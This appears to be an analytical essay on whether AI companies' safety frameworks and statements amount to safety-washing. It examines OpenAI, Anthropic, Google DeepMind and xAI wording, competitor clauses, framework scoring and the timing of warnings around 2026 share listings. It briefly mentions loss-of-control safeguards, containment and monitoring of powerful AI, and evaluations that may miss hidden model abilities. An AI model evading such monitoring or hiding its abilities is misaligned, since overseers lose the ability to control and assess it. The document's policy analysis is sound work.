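The blogger Scott Alexander, who does fear a catastrophe, took the text more seriously. In Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), he asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil promising to do everything environmentalists wanted once climate change became a real threat. The promise would sound excellent, but the company would keep pumping oil until then.

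He looked most closely at OpenAI's claim that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He pointed out that a company that believed this would release a model, wait until society and researchers had adapted to it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch a chatbot in February, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

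Alexander then tried to work out what OpenAI might really be thinking. A company with a two-year lead over less careful rivals might keep going at full speed now to save those two years for later, when there would be dangerous models to study and safety research would be more valuable. He didn't find this convincing, because OpenAI had caught up with DeepMind despite its early lead, and rivals had then matched OpenAI's own models within a few months. But if OpenAI believed this argument, it was sincere but mistaken.

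He raised the possibility that OpenAI was lying but did not decide whether it was. His advice was to thank the company and "cross our fingers really hard that they're telling the truth". He also asked it to say exactly what would trigger its commitments, and set himself a reminder to check on 1 March 2024. By then, OpenAI had published its first Preparedness Framework, which met part of his request by naming capability levels that would trigger safeguards.

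OpenAI's post partly answers both groups. The company wrote that some people think the risks of AGI are fictitious, but that "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". It also showed a draft to at least one outside critic, who published his remarks as *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*. OpenAI said it would "significantly change our plans" if the dangers of releasing models came to outweigh the benefits, which one reader of those remarks took to mean that it was ready to stop. Alexander's question about ExxonMobil still applies, because OpenAI itself would decide when the dangers outweighed the benefits.

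Two years later, OpenAI published a web page called "How we think about safety and alignment". MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), which also expresses only its author's view, accuses the company of "doublespeak". OpenAI presented the arrival of AGI as a continuous process, and treated that as a reason to trust its method of learning from each release. But it also expected that within a few years AI would begin to make the world "more different from today's world than today's is from the 1500s". The author suspects that OpenAI kept making decisions that were wrong by the standards it had earlier stated, and could find no consistent position to justify them.

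The author's best evidence comes from those earlier statements. On the new page, OpenAI offered research from 2022 as an example of a safety method that would improve as models did, but in 2023 it had written that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". OpenAI also recommended monitoring and secure containment for powerful AI, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written in 2015 that he was not optimistic that similar measures would prevent anything except accidents.

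This is better evidence of safety-washing than a missing "we believe", because it shows that the company had known of the problems it left out. But it isn't conclusive, because people can change their minds in ten years, or in two, and OpenAI did write that its plan to use AI to align superintelligence was "not yet proven". It also invited feedback from people who disagreed, which the critic appreciated. If OpenAI had changed its mind, though, it could have explained why, and the critic complains that it didn't.

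### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

When Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, some critics thought the name itself was misleading because it implied that there was a responsible way to scale, which means training larger models with more computing power.

*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), a critique from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, called the approach "misleading and overselling". It singled out Anthropic's claim that the policy required "standards appropriate to a model's potential for catastrophic risk". Anthropic had already decided which safeguards would be enough for a model that could help someone make a bioweapon, yet it wrote in the same document that it was still working out how a model might add to biological risks. SaferAI asked how the company could know that the safeguards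 were enough before measuring the danger, and whether any result would make it stop for two years.

The critique also attacked the "white knight clause", its name for an exception that would let a company go ahead with a dangerous model if it believed less responsible companies would otherwise get there first. Every company thinks it is one of the responsible ones, so the exception could excuse all of them. Anthropic's version was weaker than the one in the general proposal from ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. The warning looks perceptive now that, as Zvi wrote in 2026, Anthropic no longer promises to hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else has released one first.

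SaferAI doesn't allege bad faith in its critique. It calls the policies a nice attempt at committing to specific practices, thanks Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, for his comments, and proposes renaming the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments". The new name would address much of the complaint, since SaferAI mainly worried that policymakers would mistake voluntary steps for proof that the risks were under control.

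The harshest accusation came from Conjecture, an AI safety start-up. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe wrote that companies were using responsible scaling policies "to safety-wash scaling". They directed most of their anger at people who supported these policies but privately thought that all progress towards AGI should stop. They named Paul Christiano, who led the organisation where METR began. They argued that hiding a belief in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

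Readers objected that this is not what most people mean by lying. Someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. Another reader pointed out that many of the supporters might not believe progress should stop.

One reader who did not fully share Leahy and Gabe's view supplied better evidence than they did. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, a senator asked Altman about his earlier remark that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman talked about jobs and, when pressed, said his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world". The reader considered this a lie of omission. But OpenAI had written three months earlier that it would treat the risks as existential, so it was not keeping the idea from the public.

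Conjecture's allies were also campaigning against the policies. In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) argued that voluntary commitments from AI companies were an inappropriate and insufficient response to the risk of extinction. His group, Control AI, goes further in *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, where it calls the policies "ostensibly cautious". It also takes credit for ensuring that the Bletchley summit's closing statement did not endorse them.

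The fullest defence came from Evan Hubinger, who had helped to draft Anthropic's policy and had earlier spent three years at MIRI. In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), he agreed that AI might have to stop advancing, but argued that anyone who wants a pause needs to say what would end it. A scaling policy can contain that condition. His plan had several steps:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when a model reaches certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet certain safety targets.
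2. They admit openly that nobody yet knows which test could show that a model capable of taking over is safe.
3. Governments turn these promises into law.
4. Researchers learn to understand the inner workings of models well enough to create the missing test. If they fail, scaling stays blocked.

He thought companies would agree to this because the strictest conditions would apply only to future models, and it is easier to give up a possible future gain than a present one.

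Hubinger's defence is a good answer to the accusation of bad faith. Collman and colleagues think Anthropic's policy shows unreasonable confidence in tests of what models can do. Hubinger argued at length, under his own name, that careful engineers can make such tests reliable, and that only tests of what a model would choose to do remain unsolved. If he was wrong, at least one person who worked on the policy was sincerely wrong. His sincerity doesn't settle what Anthropic's leaders believed, but it makes an honest mistake more likely.

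The admitted gap in his plan worried some readers. A commenter on *RSPs are pauses done right* feared that people under pressure to produce results would fill it with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". If that happened, a policy could become misleading over the years without anyone deciding to deceive. *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* called Anthropic's policy an IOU "on the most important questions" but judged this to be probably acceptable.

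Early in 2025, another commenter observed that after about a year and a half, Anthropic had still not published its requirements for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. Hubinger has separately denied a claim that the company had not specified its ASL-4 thresholds. He pointed to two in the policy and said Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it. Both he and the commenter could be right, because a threshold determines when a company needs stronger safeguards but not what those safeguards must be.

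*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a later defence written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, concedes part of the critics' case. It notes that the company had always reserved the right to revise its policy, including its most important commitments, but acknowledges that it had been "easy to get the impression" that Anthropic was binding itself. Readers could have found that right in the text. But if many careful people misread the document in the company's favour, the company had reason to correct them, and how much blame it deserves depends on when it noticed the misreading.

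### Google DeepMind's papers

In April 2025, Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long strategy document. Collman and colleagues didn't review it in full, but they thought it left the basic flaws of the company's approach in place. They also called its publication "laudable" and valued that it made some of the company's assumptions more explicit. So they criticize the plan as inadequate, but they consider the paper more open than the company's safety framework.

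An earlier Google DeepMind paper shows how far apart the two groups of critics are. The company tested its Gemini models for dangerous capabilities and reported no evidence of strong ones. In a 2024 episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender dismissed the work as "the same nonsense we critique regularly", because she rejects the idea that such models have dangerous capabilities. Collman and colleagues would worry that the tests had missed something. A warning that Gemini might have hidden abilities would have been closer to what they want, but would have given Bender more to object to.

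### Statements made in 2026

The texts accused in 2026 are mostly essays and proposals. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic suggested in June that the industry could suspend development of the most advanced AI, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead. OpenAI proposed an international body that could "slow frontier development if necessary", and predicted that AI would be able to design its successors by March 2028. The protest movement Stop AI called the companies' commitments empty words. Marcus thought the talk of a slowdown was marketing before a share sale. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors.

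Sacks accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the danger, but he thinks it really does want the regulation it asks for. Critics like Stop AI instead think that the danger is real and the promises are false.

In September, both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the American government's AI testing centre and now works for an evaluation group, told the Associated Press that it was "a little ambiguous" what this meant. He asked whether evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent. He didn't accuse anyone of insincerity, and his own group would like more access.

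Both companies answered the general suspicion in the same article. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI mentioned its recent pause in training and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". These replies address whether the companies are serious about future dangers, but not Shoker's point about weapons and other present uses.

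### Who uses the word

The two critics who use the word "safety-washing" make the strongest claims about motive, but neither analyzes a company's text closely. The critics who quote the documents at length avoid the word.

| Critic | Target | Uses the word? | What the critic says about motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoSoc | Bletchley Park summit | Yes | OpenAI does not care about the harm it does |
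| Leahy and Gabe | Responsible scaling policies | Yes | Supporters lie for personal gain |
| Collman and colleagues | Five safety frameworks | No | Unknown, but the faults are no coincidence |
| *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* | Anthropic's policy and the ARC Evals proposal | No | Misleading effect only |
| Astral Codex Ten | "Planning for AGI and beyond" | No | Possibly lying, possibly mistaken |
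| MIRI | "How we think about safety and alignment" | No | Evasion, to escape a public-relations problem |
| Bender | "Planning for AGI and beyond" | Not as quoted | Self-importance |
| Whittaker | Warnings of 2026 | Not as quoted | None alleged |
| Shoker | Warnings of 2026 | Not as quoted | None alleged |
| Kokotajlo | Warnings of 2026 | Not as quoted | The talk redirects political will |

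## Does vague or unfalsifiable wording show safety-washing?

Critics who quote safety publications at length mostly object to the wording. Collman and colleagues, for example, asked how anyone could tell whether OpenAI had tested its models "as often as needed". Complaints like this conflate three faults. A promise can be vague, with no definite content; discretionary, so that only the company decides whether it has met a condition; or unfalsifiable, so that no event would break it. An honest company could commit some of these faults more easily than others, so they are not equally good evidence of safety-washing.

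### A test for promises

A landlord can commit each fault separately. "I will keep the boiler in good order" is vague, because the landlord and the tenant may have different ideas of good order. "I will repair the boiler whenever I judge that it needs repair" is clear enough, but a cold flat doesn't show what the landlord judged. "I may repair the boiler" rules nothing out, because it is consistent with both repairing the boiler and leaving it broken.

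All three faults can be found by asking what an outsider would have to observe to say that the company broke its promise. If the promise is vague, outsiders will give different answers because they disagree about what the company promised. If it is discretionary, they would need evidence of the company's own verdict, such as minutes in which managers conclude that a safeguard is too weak and release the model anyway. If it is unfalsifiable, no observation would show a breach. A promise passes this breach test when an outsider can describe the breach in advance, as with "I will repair the boiler within two days of a complaint."

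A promise can be definite even if a breach would be hard to catch. For example, a company's promise never to keep a copy of its model on a laptop is definite, though only an employee or an auditor is likely to discover a breach. A vague promise may still be worth something. Courts routinely apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but a judge or jury decides what is reasonable. Stelling and colleagues found that in most safety frameworks, the company's own executives make the final decision.

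### Four sentences from safety frameworks

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wrote in its August 2025 framework that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues point out that it gave no detail about these standards. If a thief copied the model, xAI could reply that appropriate standards sometimes fail. If it turned out that xAI did not encrypt the model, it could reply that encryption was not appropriate. The sentence is vague. Amazon, by contrast, named the encryption standard it uses, so an auditor would know what to look for.

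OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models with High capability to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before they are deployed". Harm counts as severe if it kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but the framework leaves "sufficiently" to the company's judgment. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can accept or reject its recommendation. So even a leaked memo in which the group called the safeguards too weak would not establish a breach, because the leaders could say they had judged otherwise.

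Google DeepMind's framework contains an unfalsifiable sentence about safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. In version 3.0, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, the company wrote that its safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". It complies whether or not it updates them. In the previous version, it wrote that it would update the safety case through testing and revisions to its threat models. An outsider could have caught a breach of that commitment by finding that the company had revised a threat model but not the safety case.

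The OpenAI framework that uses the phrase "sufficiently minimize" also contains a commitment whose breach an outsider can describe. If a model reaches Critical capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI would breach this commitment if it kept developing such a model without specifying them. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI's policy on halting development 50% because it did not cover withdrawing models already in use, though this was still the joint highest score.

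Even here, OpenAI has some discretion, because it decides whether a model is Critical using what it calls "holistic judgment". But on 1 September 2026, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had reported preliminary evidence that Astra might do so. An outsider can therefore ask when OpenAI specified the Critical safeguards, and whether it was developing a model it considered Critical before then. Both questions have definite answers, unlike the question of whether a company meets "appropriate information security standards".

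Critics should check that a sentence is a promise before complaining that it cannot be broken. Anthropic wrote in its log of policy changes that it remains free to introduce pauses in development "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate". No event could contradict this statement, but it only preserves a freedom, so it would mislead only readers who took it as an assurance that Anthropic will pause.

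Stated expectations are more likely to mislead. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote of the Critical level that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, the day it reported the preliminary evidence about Astra. If the new text came too late, OpenAI made a bad forecast but did not break a promise, though a hurried reader could easily have mistaken the sentence for a promise.

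### The competitor clause

OpenAI's framework also makes an exception if another developer produces a model with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust its own safeguards in that area, provided it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

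Parts of this clause do well on the breach test. If OpenAI secretly weakened its safeguards, a former employee could expose the breach. Outside testers could compare the two companies' safeguards by trying the same attacks on both models. Only the most important condition, the judgement about overall risk, is purely discretionary.

The condition also becomes easier to meet the more a rival has already raised the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 2% a year and that an unprotected OpenAI model would raise it to 6%, which is clearly a meaningful increase. If a rival has already released a similar model without protection, the chance is already 6%, and OpenAI's model might raise it only to 6.5%, since most attackers already have what they need. OpenAI could reasonably call that half-point increase small. Several companies could reason the same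 way, and their small increases would add up.

Because this clause requires a company to stay more protective than its rival, two companies that both had it could not keep undercutting each other. But a single careless company could allow all the others to lower their safeguards until they were only slightly better than its own.

A less conspicuous passage in the framework, on how the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, may matter more. Under it, the group is to consider "the baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. Read literally, this could let a rival's carelessness influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions about whether safeguards are sufficient, without OpenAI invoking the exception or announcing anything.

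Other companies have provisions like OpenAI's. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk from competitors, and that Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Anthropic's 2025 policy said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Stelling and colleagues warn that such provisions could weaken standards across the industry. They also report that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, replied that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it abandoned its pledge to pause, arguing that if responsible developers stopped, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

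The competitor clause is poor evidence of safety-washing, because a company that wanted only to look responsible would do better to leave it out. In the clause, OpenAI discloses to the public and regulators when it might protect them less. If OpenAI advertised the main promise and never mentioned the exception, the advertising would be misleading, rather than the clause itself.

### What the frameworks have in common

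Companies share much of their wording. METR sorted the contents of twelve frameworks into nine common elements. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, measures for accountability, and plans for updating the policy. Eleven cover protecting the model against theft. Nine give conditions for halting deployment, and nine specify when the company will test its models. Only seven describe efforts to draw out a model's full abilities during testing.

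METR checked whether each element was present, a much easier standard to meet than the breach test. For instance, it defined accountability as an intention to set up oversight. It also credited xAI with capability thresholds, though xAI said it "may utilize" them.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have used similar wording in their thresholds for biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice. Anthropic's 2025 policy referred to a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, and Microsoft's refers to "meaningful uplift". OpenAI's threshold is more definite than it sounds, because it defines a novice and uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A researcher could give one group of novices the model and another group only the older tools, then measure how far each group got. But OpenAI does not specify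 how large the difference has to be.

Wording that many companies share is poor evidence of whether any one of them is safety-washing, especially as they borrow from each other. In footnotes to its framework, OpenAI says that Meta's framework influenced its criteria for which dangers to track, and that its internal reports parallel Anthropic's. If a phrase spread by borrowing, finding it in twelve documents doesn't give a critic twelve independent pieces of evidence.

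### Scoring the frameworks against 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI wrote the most detailed study of what companies commit to. They took their criteria from a 2025 paper by Campos and others, which adapts risk management from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria include whether a company states the greatest risk it is willing to accept and whether it has an executive responsible for risk.

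The 65 criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them (which includes safeguards and security), and governance. Within each area, Stelling and colleagues gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% in the four areas, and 34% overall.

A company could score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% for not mentioning the subject and 100% for exemplary text. Wording such as "we may" scored lower than "we will". One researcher drafted the scores for three of the areas, a second drafted those for governance, and two others checked all 780 for consistency.

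Anthropic scored highest, just ahead of OpenAI, which scored 33%. G42, based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best text available for every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median | Best company | Copying the best text for every criterion |
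|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |

The companies scored especially poorly on commitments to look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Nine of the twelve scored zero, and none scored above 10%. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control, where an AI system acts on its own against people's wishes, was 6%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a promise that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round them would succeed. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

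These are serious gaps, but a low score does not show that a company is insincere. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so a company that does more than it promises scores too low and one that ignores its promises scores too high. They cite xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a system card after committing to share test results. They also scored whether a company had a process, not how good the process was, so a company could score well with a danger threshold set far too high to protect anyone.

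A company that was safety-washing would have a reason to write a framework that scores well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that public scoring may encourage strong promises made mainly for reputation. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best text came from a company outside the five they considered the leaders in AI capability. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that such companies can publish ambitious promises more easily because they are under less pressure to carry them out.

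The exact scores also depend on judgement. Another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, partly because it also counted evidence outside the frameworks. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which came third. The study's criteria come from Campos, who is also one of its authors. The Anthropic framework that came first was the May 2025 version, which Anthropic has since replaced.

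### Why an honest company might be vague

The companies' best defence is that nobody yet knows how to write these documents precisely. According to METR, Microsoft said in its framework that it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility" while the understanding of AI risk is still developing.

A precise threshold can easily be the wrong one. Suppose that in 2023 a company had promised to pause once a model scored 80% on a biology exam. A model might pass within a year and still be useless to a beginner in a laboratory, because the exam tests facts and the beginner needs practical skills. The company would have to pause unnecessarily or break its promise. Another model might score only 70% but be able to operate laboratory equipment, and the company would not have to pause.

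OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves itself is a real example of the same difficulty. A model can reach the Critical level in two ways. One is to produce an improvement as large as that between two of OpenAI's earlier models, o1 and o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and to sustain this pace for several months. This criterion is precise, but nobody could confirm it until AI had already been advancing at that pace for months. The other is to become a "superhuman research-scientist agent". OpenAI could notice that much sooner, but people will disagree about what the phrase means.

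Some thresholds can still be precise despite this uncertainty. Anthropic has one for AI that automates AI research, which a model can reach by doubling the rate of progress. The policy defines doubling as two years' progress in one year. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the rate would raise it to 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Anthropic compares the rate with both what it would have expected and the fastest pace achieved without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. It still has to judge whether automation is a plausible cause, so even this precise threshold involves discretion.

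The defence seems to work better for risk analysis than for governance, judging by the scores in each area. A company that copied the best text on every criterion would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risks, and Stelling and colleagues think the methods for this may not exist yet. It would score 75% for governance, where banks and nuclear operators have long had suitable arrangements. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to say who can stop a release or which committee reviews it, so vagueness about such things is harder to excuse and is somewhat better evidence of safety-washing.

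Vague wording is even harder to excuse when a company used to be precise. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that might review its decisions, but version 3.0 replaced them with the "appropriate governance function". xAI changed what it "would" do in its February 2025 draft framework to what it "may" do in the August version. For example, its promise to notify law enforcement immediately in some circumstances became "we may notify". Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes.

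A company may have innocent reasons for making its commitments less definite. It may have reorganised its committees or learned that its old threshold was wrong, or its lawyers may have become more cautious. California can now fine a company for breaking its own framework, so even a company that intends to keep every promise has a reason to make fewer definite ones. But a company with such reasons can publish them. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with giving extensive public reasons when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

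A good way to test the defence is to check whether the company names the unsettled question, as it should be able to do if it is vague because the science is unsettled. Anthropic does this when it writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which safeguards will be enough. It now asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and admits that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. This is still vague, but readers can see that Anthropic has not solved the problem.

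OpenAI's wording passes because it admits an uncertainty that Collman and colleagues stressed, that tests can miss a model's abilities. Its framework describes a one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use. The framework says OpenAI takes this uncertainty into account in its assessments but doesn't explain how. xAI's phrase "appropriate information security standards" fails because it admits no scientific uncertainty. There was none to admit, since many organisations know how to protect computer files.

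A company can also use an admission of ignorance as an excuse. Cohere left several dangers, including AI that copies itself, out of its framework because it considered the studies of them immature. Google DeepMind was similarly uncertain about misaligned models but kept that danger in its framework, though it called its thresholds "exploratory" and did not say how much of the risk it would accept. Neither company misled readers about these gaps, since both were open about them, but Google DeepMind at least told readers that the danger was worth watching.

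A company that can't define "safe enough" can still make definite promises about procedure. In its framework, OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its tests and its reasons for each major deployment. A major deployment without them would visibly break that promise. In a November 2026 post on risk management, OpenAI wrote that a model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage of development. That requirement is also definite, but OpenAI wrote in the same post only that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. However, a company can keep procedural promises and achieve nothing. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised outside reviews about once a year, but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

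### Would a standard form help?

People who worry about AI risk argued about standard forms in the comments under Scholl's 2022 post, before most of these frameworks existed. The forms were "X-Risk Sheets", questionnaires for researchers who claim that a paper reduces existential risk from AI. One commenter, whose group had introduced the sheets, said the sheets required researchers to explain their thinking and gather evidence that they were not merely making AI more capable.

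Another commenter thought the sheets would increase safety-washing. They reminded him of the safety questionnaires in his psychology classes, which most students adjusted just before the deadline to fit what they already wanted to do. He pointed to a completed sheet for a paper on teaching AI to forecast events, which claimed that better forecasts could help political leaders make better decisions in a turbulent world. He objected that almost any AI paper could make a claim like this. He had spent about two years building a forecasting platform and had stopped because he didn't think it mattered for alignment. He feared that if the sheets became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel obliged to say something.

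A supporter of the questionnaires, who worked for the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, agreed that people would exploit them but thought people would exploit blog posts, social influence and vagueness much more. Without a questionnaire, the forecasting researchers could still tell funders that their paper helped with safety, and could change the story for each audience. Filling one in made them commit to an explanation that others could attack. Researchers whose work mainly made AI more capable would have to admit it or construct "a contorted and falsifiable argument otherwise". The supporter conceded that it would be worrying if every conference required the questionnaires, and preferred to limit them to papers that claimed to be about safety or sought safety funding.

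Both predictions can now be checked against companies' safety frameworks. After the Seoul summit, some companies published documents with little in them, roughly as the sceptic feared. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scored 10% in the study by Stelling and colleagues and described no measures to protect its models from theft. But Stelling and colleagues could show exactly what was missing because Naver had published a framework. They could also compare xAI's "would" with its "may" because xAI had published both.

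## Does the timing of a publication show safety-washing?

A company chooses when to publish, so if a document appears just before a summit, a vote or a share sale, critics often infer that the company wrote it for that event and is therefore only pretending to care about safety.

A convenient publication date can suggest why a company published something, but it can't show a gap between the company's claims and the truth, which the charge of safety-washing also requires. For example, a charity that wants stricter tobacco laws will release its study of lung cancer in the week before the vote, when legislators are paying attention, and the study may still be accurate.

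### The stock listings of 2026

The most prominent recent case concerns Anthropic's and OpenAI's initial public offerings (IPOs), the first sale of a company's shares to the public. On 1 June 2026, Anthropic announced that it had confidentially sent American regulators a draft S-1, the filing required for an IPO. Three days later, Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its own successors could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for. It wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", a passage quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

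OpenAI disclosed its own filing on Monday 8 June, in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). The same day, it published *Built for broad benefit*, which proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

More warnings followed in September. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote that "no one is prepared for the consequences" of continued rapid progress, and Altman reposted his essay, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier". Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his argument that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion.

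Gary Marcus said in June that the companies' talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", which he thought was aimed at the public backlash against AI. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic called for a pause soon after its IPO filing. In September, the analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press that the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors before the share sales and the November midterm elections. He thought the biggest companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller competitors.

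Kristy Loke, who studies AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the calls to slow down came at a "very suspicious" time. She was referring to competition from cheap Chinese models that customers can download and run themselves, which were undercutting the American companies on price. Mozilla had estimated in September that the best downloadable models were a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones.

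Loke believes the companies have real safety concerns as well as "some commercial anxiety". Max von Thun thinks many of their beliefs are sincere but commercially convenient, because the companies are spending huge sums, have little protection from cheaper rivals, and want to raise money from the public. If he and Loke are right, the companies mostly believe their own warnings. They could still be safety-washing if they exaggerate what they are prepared to do about the danger.

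Anthropic told the Associated Press that it had been calling for regulation for several years, which is a good answer to the charge about timing. OpenAI could have given the same answer, since Daily Sabah notes that the company has been asking since 2023 for an international authority with the power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Instead, OpenAI mentioned its recent pause in training, which doesn't address the timing. The listings can't explain where these ideas came from, but they might explain why both companies repeated them within days of announcing their filings.

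### How many days are suspicious?

Marcus, Rolfes and Loke connect much the same warnings to a share sale, an election and foreign competition. The Associated Press suggested a fourth event, the September resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who publicly called for a pause. With so many events to choose from, a critic can find one around the time of almost any publication.

If twelve notable dates fall at random in a year, and a document looks suspicious when it appears within two weeks of any of them, then about 63% of all days are suspicious. Each date makes 29 days suspicious, the date itself and 14 days on either side. A given day therefore has a 336/365 chance, or about 92%, of falling outside the window around one date, and a (336/365)¹² chance, or about 37%, of falling outside all twelve.

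If sincere companies publish on random days, 63% of sincere documents will have suspicious timing. Even if 90% of safety-washing documents do too, a critic who put the chance of safety-washing at 50% before considering a document's suspicious timing should raise it only to about 59%. A stricter rule would flag fewer sincere documents. If only the event itself and the two weeks before it count, 40% of days are suspicious. Narrowing the window to three days on either side of the event reduces that to 21%.

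Twelve dates is a realistic number, because one share sale can produce six of them. Anthropic submitted its draft on 1 June and made the prospectus public on 26 October. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company then amended the filing on 2 November, set a price range on 10 November, fixed the price on 18 November and began trading the next day. Under the two-week rule, those six dates make 82 days suspicious, or 22% of the year.

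The companies also publish so often that some safety publication will appear near any event. Daily Sabah reported in June that Anthropic and OpenAI were each releasing a new model roughly every four to six weeks, and Anthropic issues a system card with every release. If a company releases a model and its system card every five weeks, the chance that a card appears within two weeks of a given event is 29/35, or about 83%, and if it releases them every four weeks, a card is certain to appear in that window.

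A critic who names a single event in advance has a much stronger case. Only 8% of the days in a year fall within two weeks of the event. If half of all safety-washing documents appeared in that window, finding a document there would raise the probability that it is safety-washing from 50% to about 86%. But this assumes that sincere companies ignore the event, and they have the same reason as the tobacco charity not to ignore it. If 40% of sincere documents also appeared in the window, the probability would rise only to about 56%.

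Chance alone does not explain the June warnings very well. Anthropic published them within three days of the filing, and a document published on a random day has about a 2% chance of landing that close to one particular date. That figure would be fair only if someone had picked out the filing beforehand. But Anthropic controlled both dates and may well have planned them together. It would also have had an honest reason to do so, because a company about to ask the public for money should tell people what worries it before they buy.

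OpenAI made the two announcements on the same day, but it said of the filing, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it". If that was the reason, OpenAI chose the date partly to get ahead of the press.

The timing of Amodei's September essay fits the listing less well. He published it 44 days before the prospectus became public and 68 days before trading began, so even the generous two-week rule would not connect it to either. He published it within days of Coxon's resignation, which suggests he was answering a public accusation. Companies do this whether or not they are sincere.

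### Testing the marketing explanation

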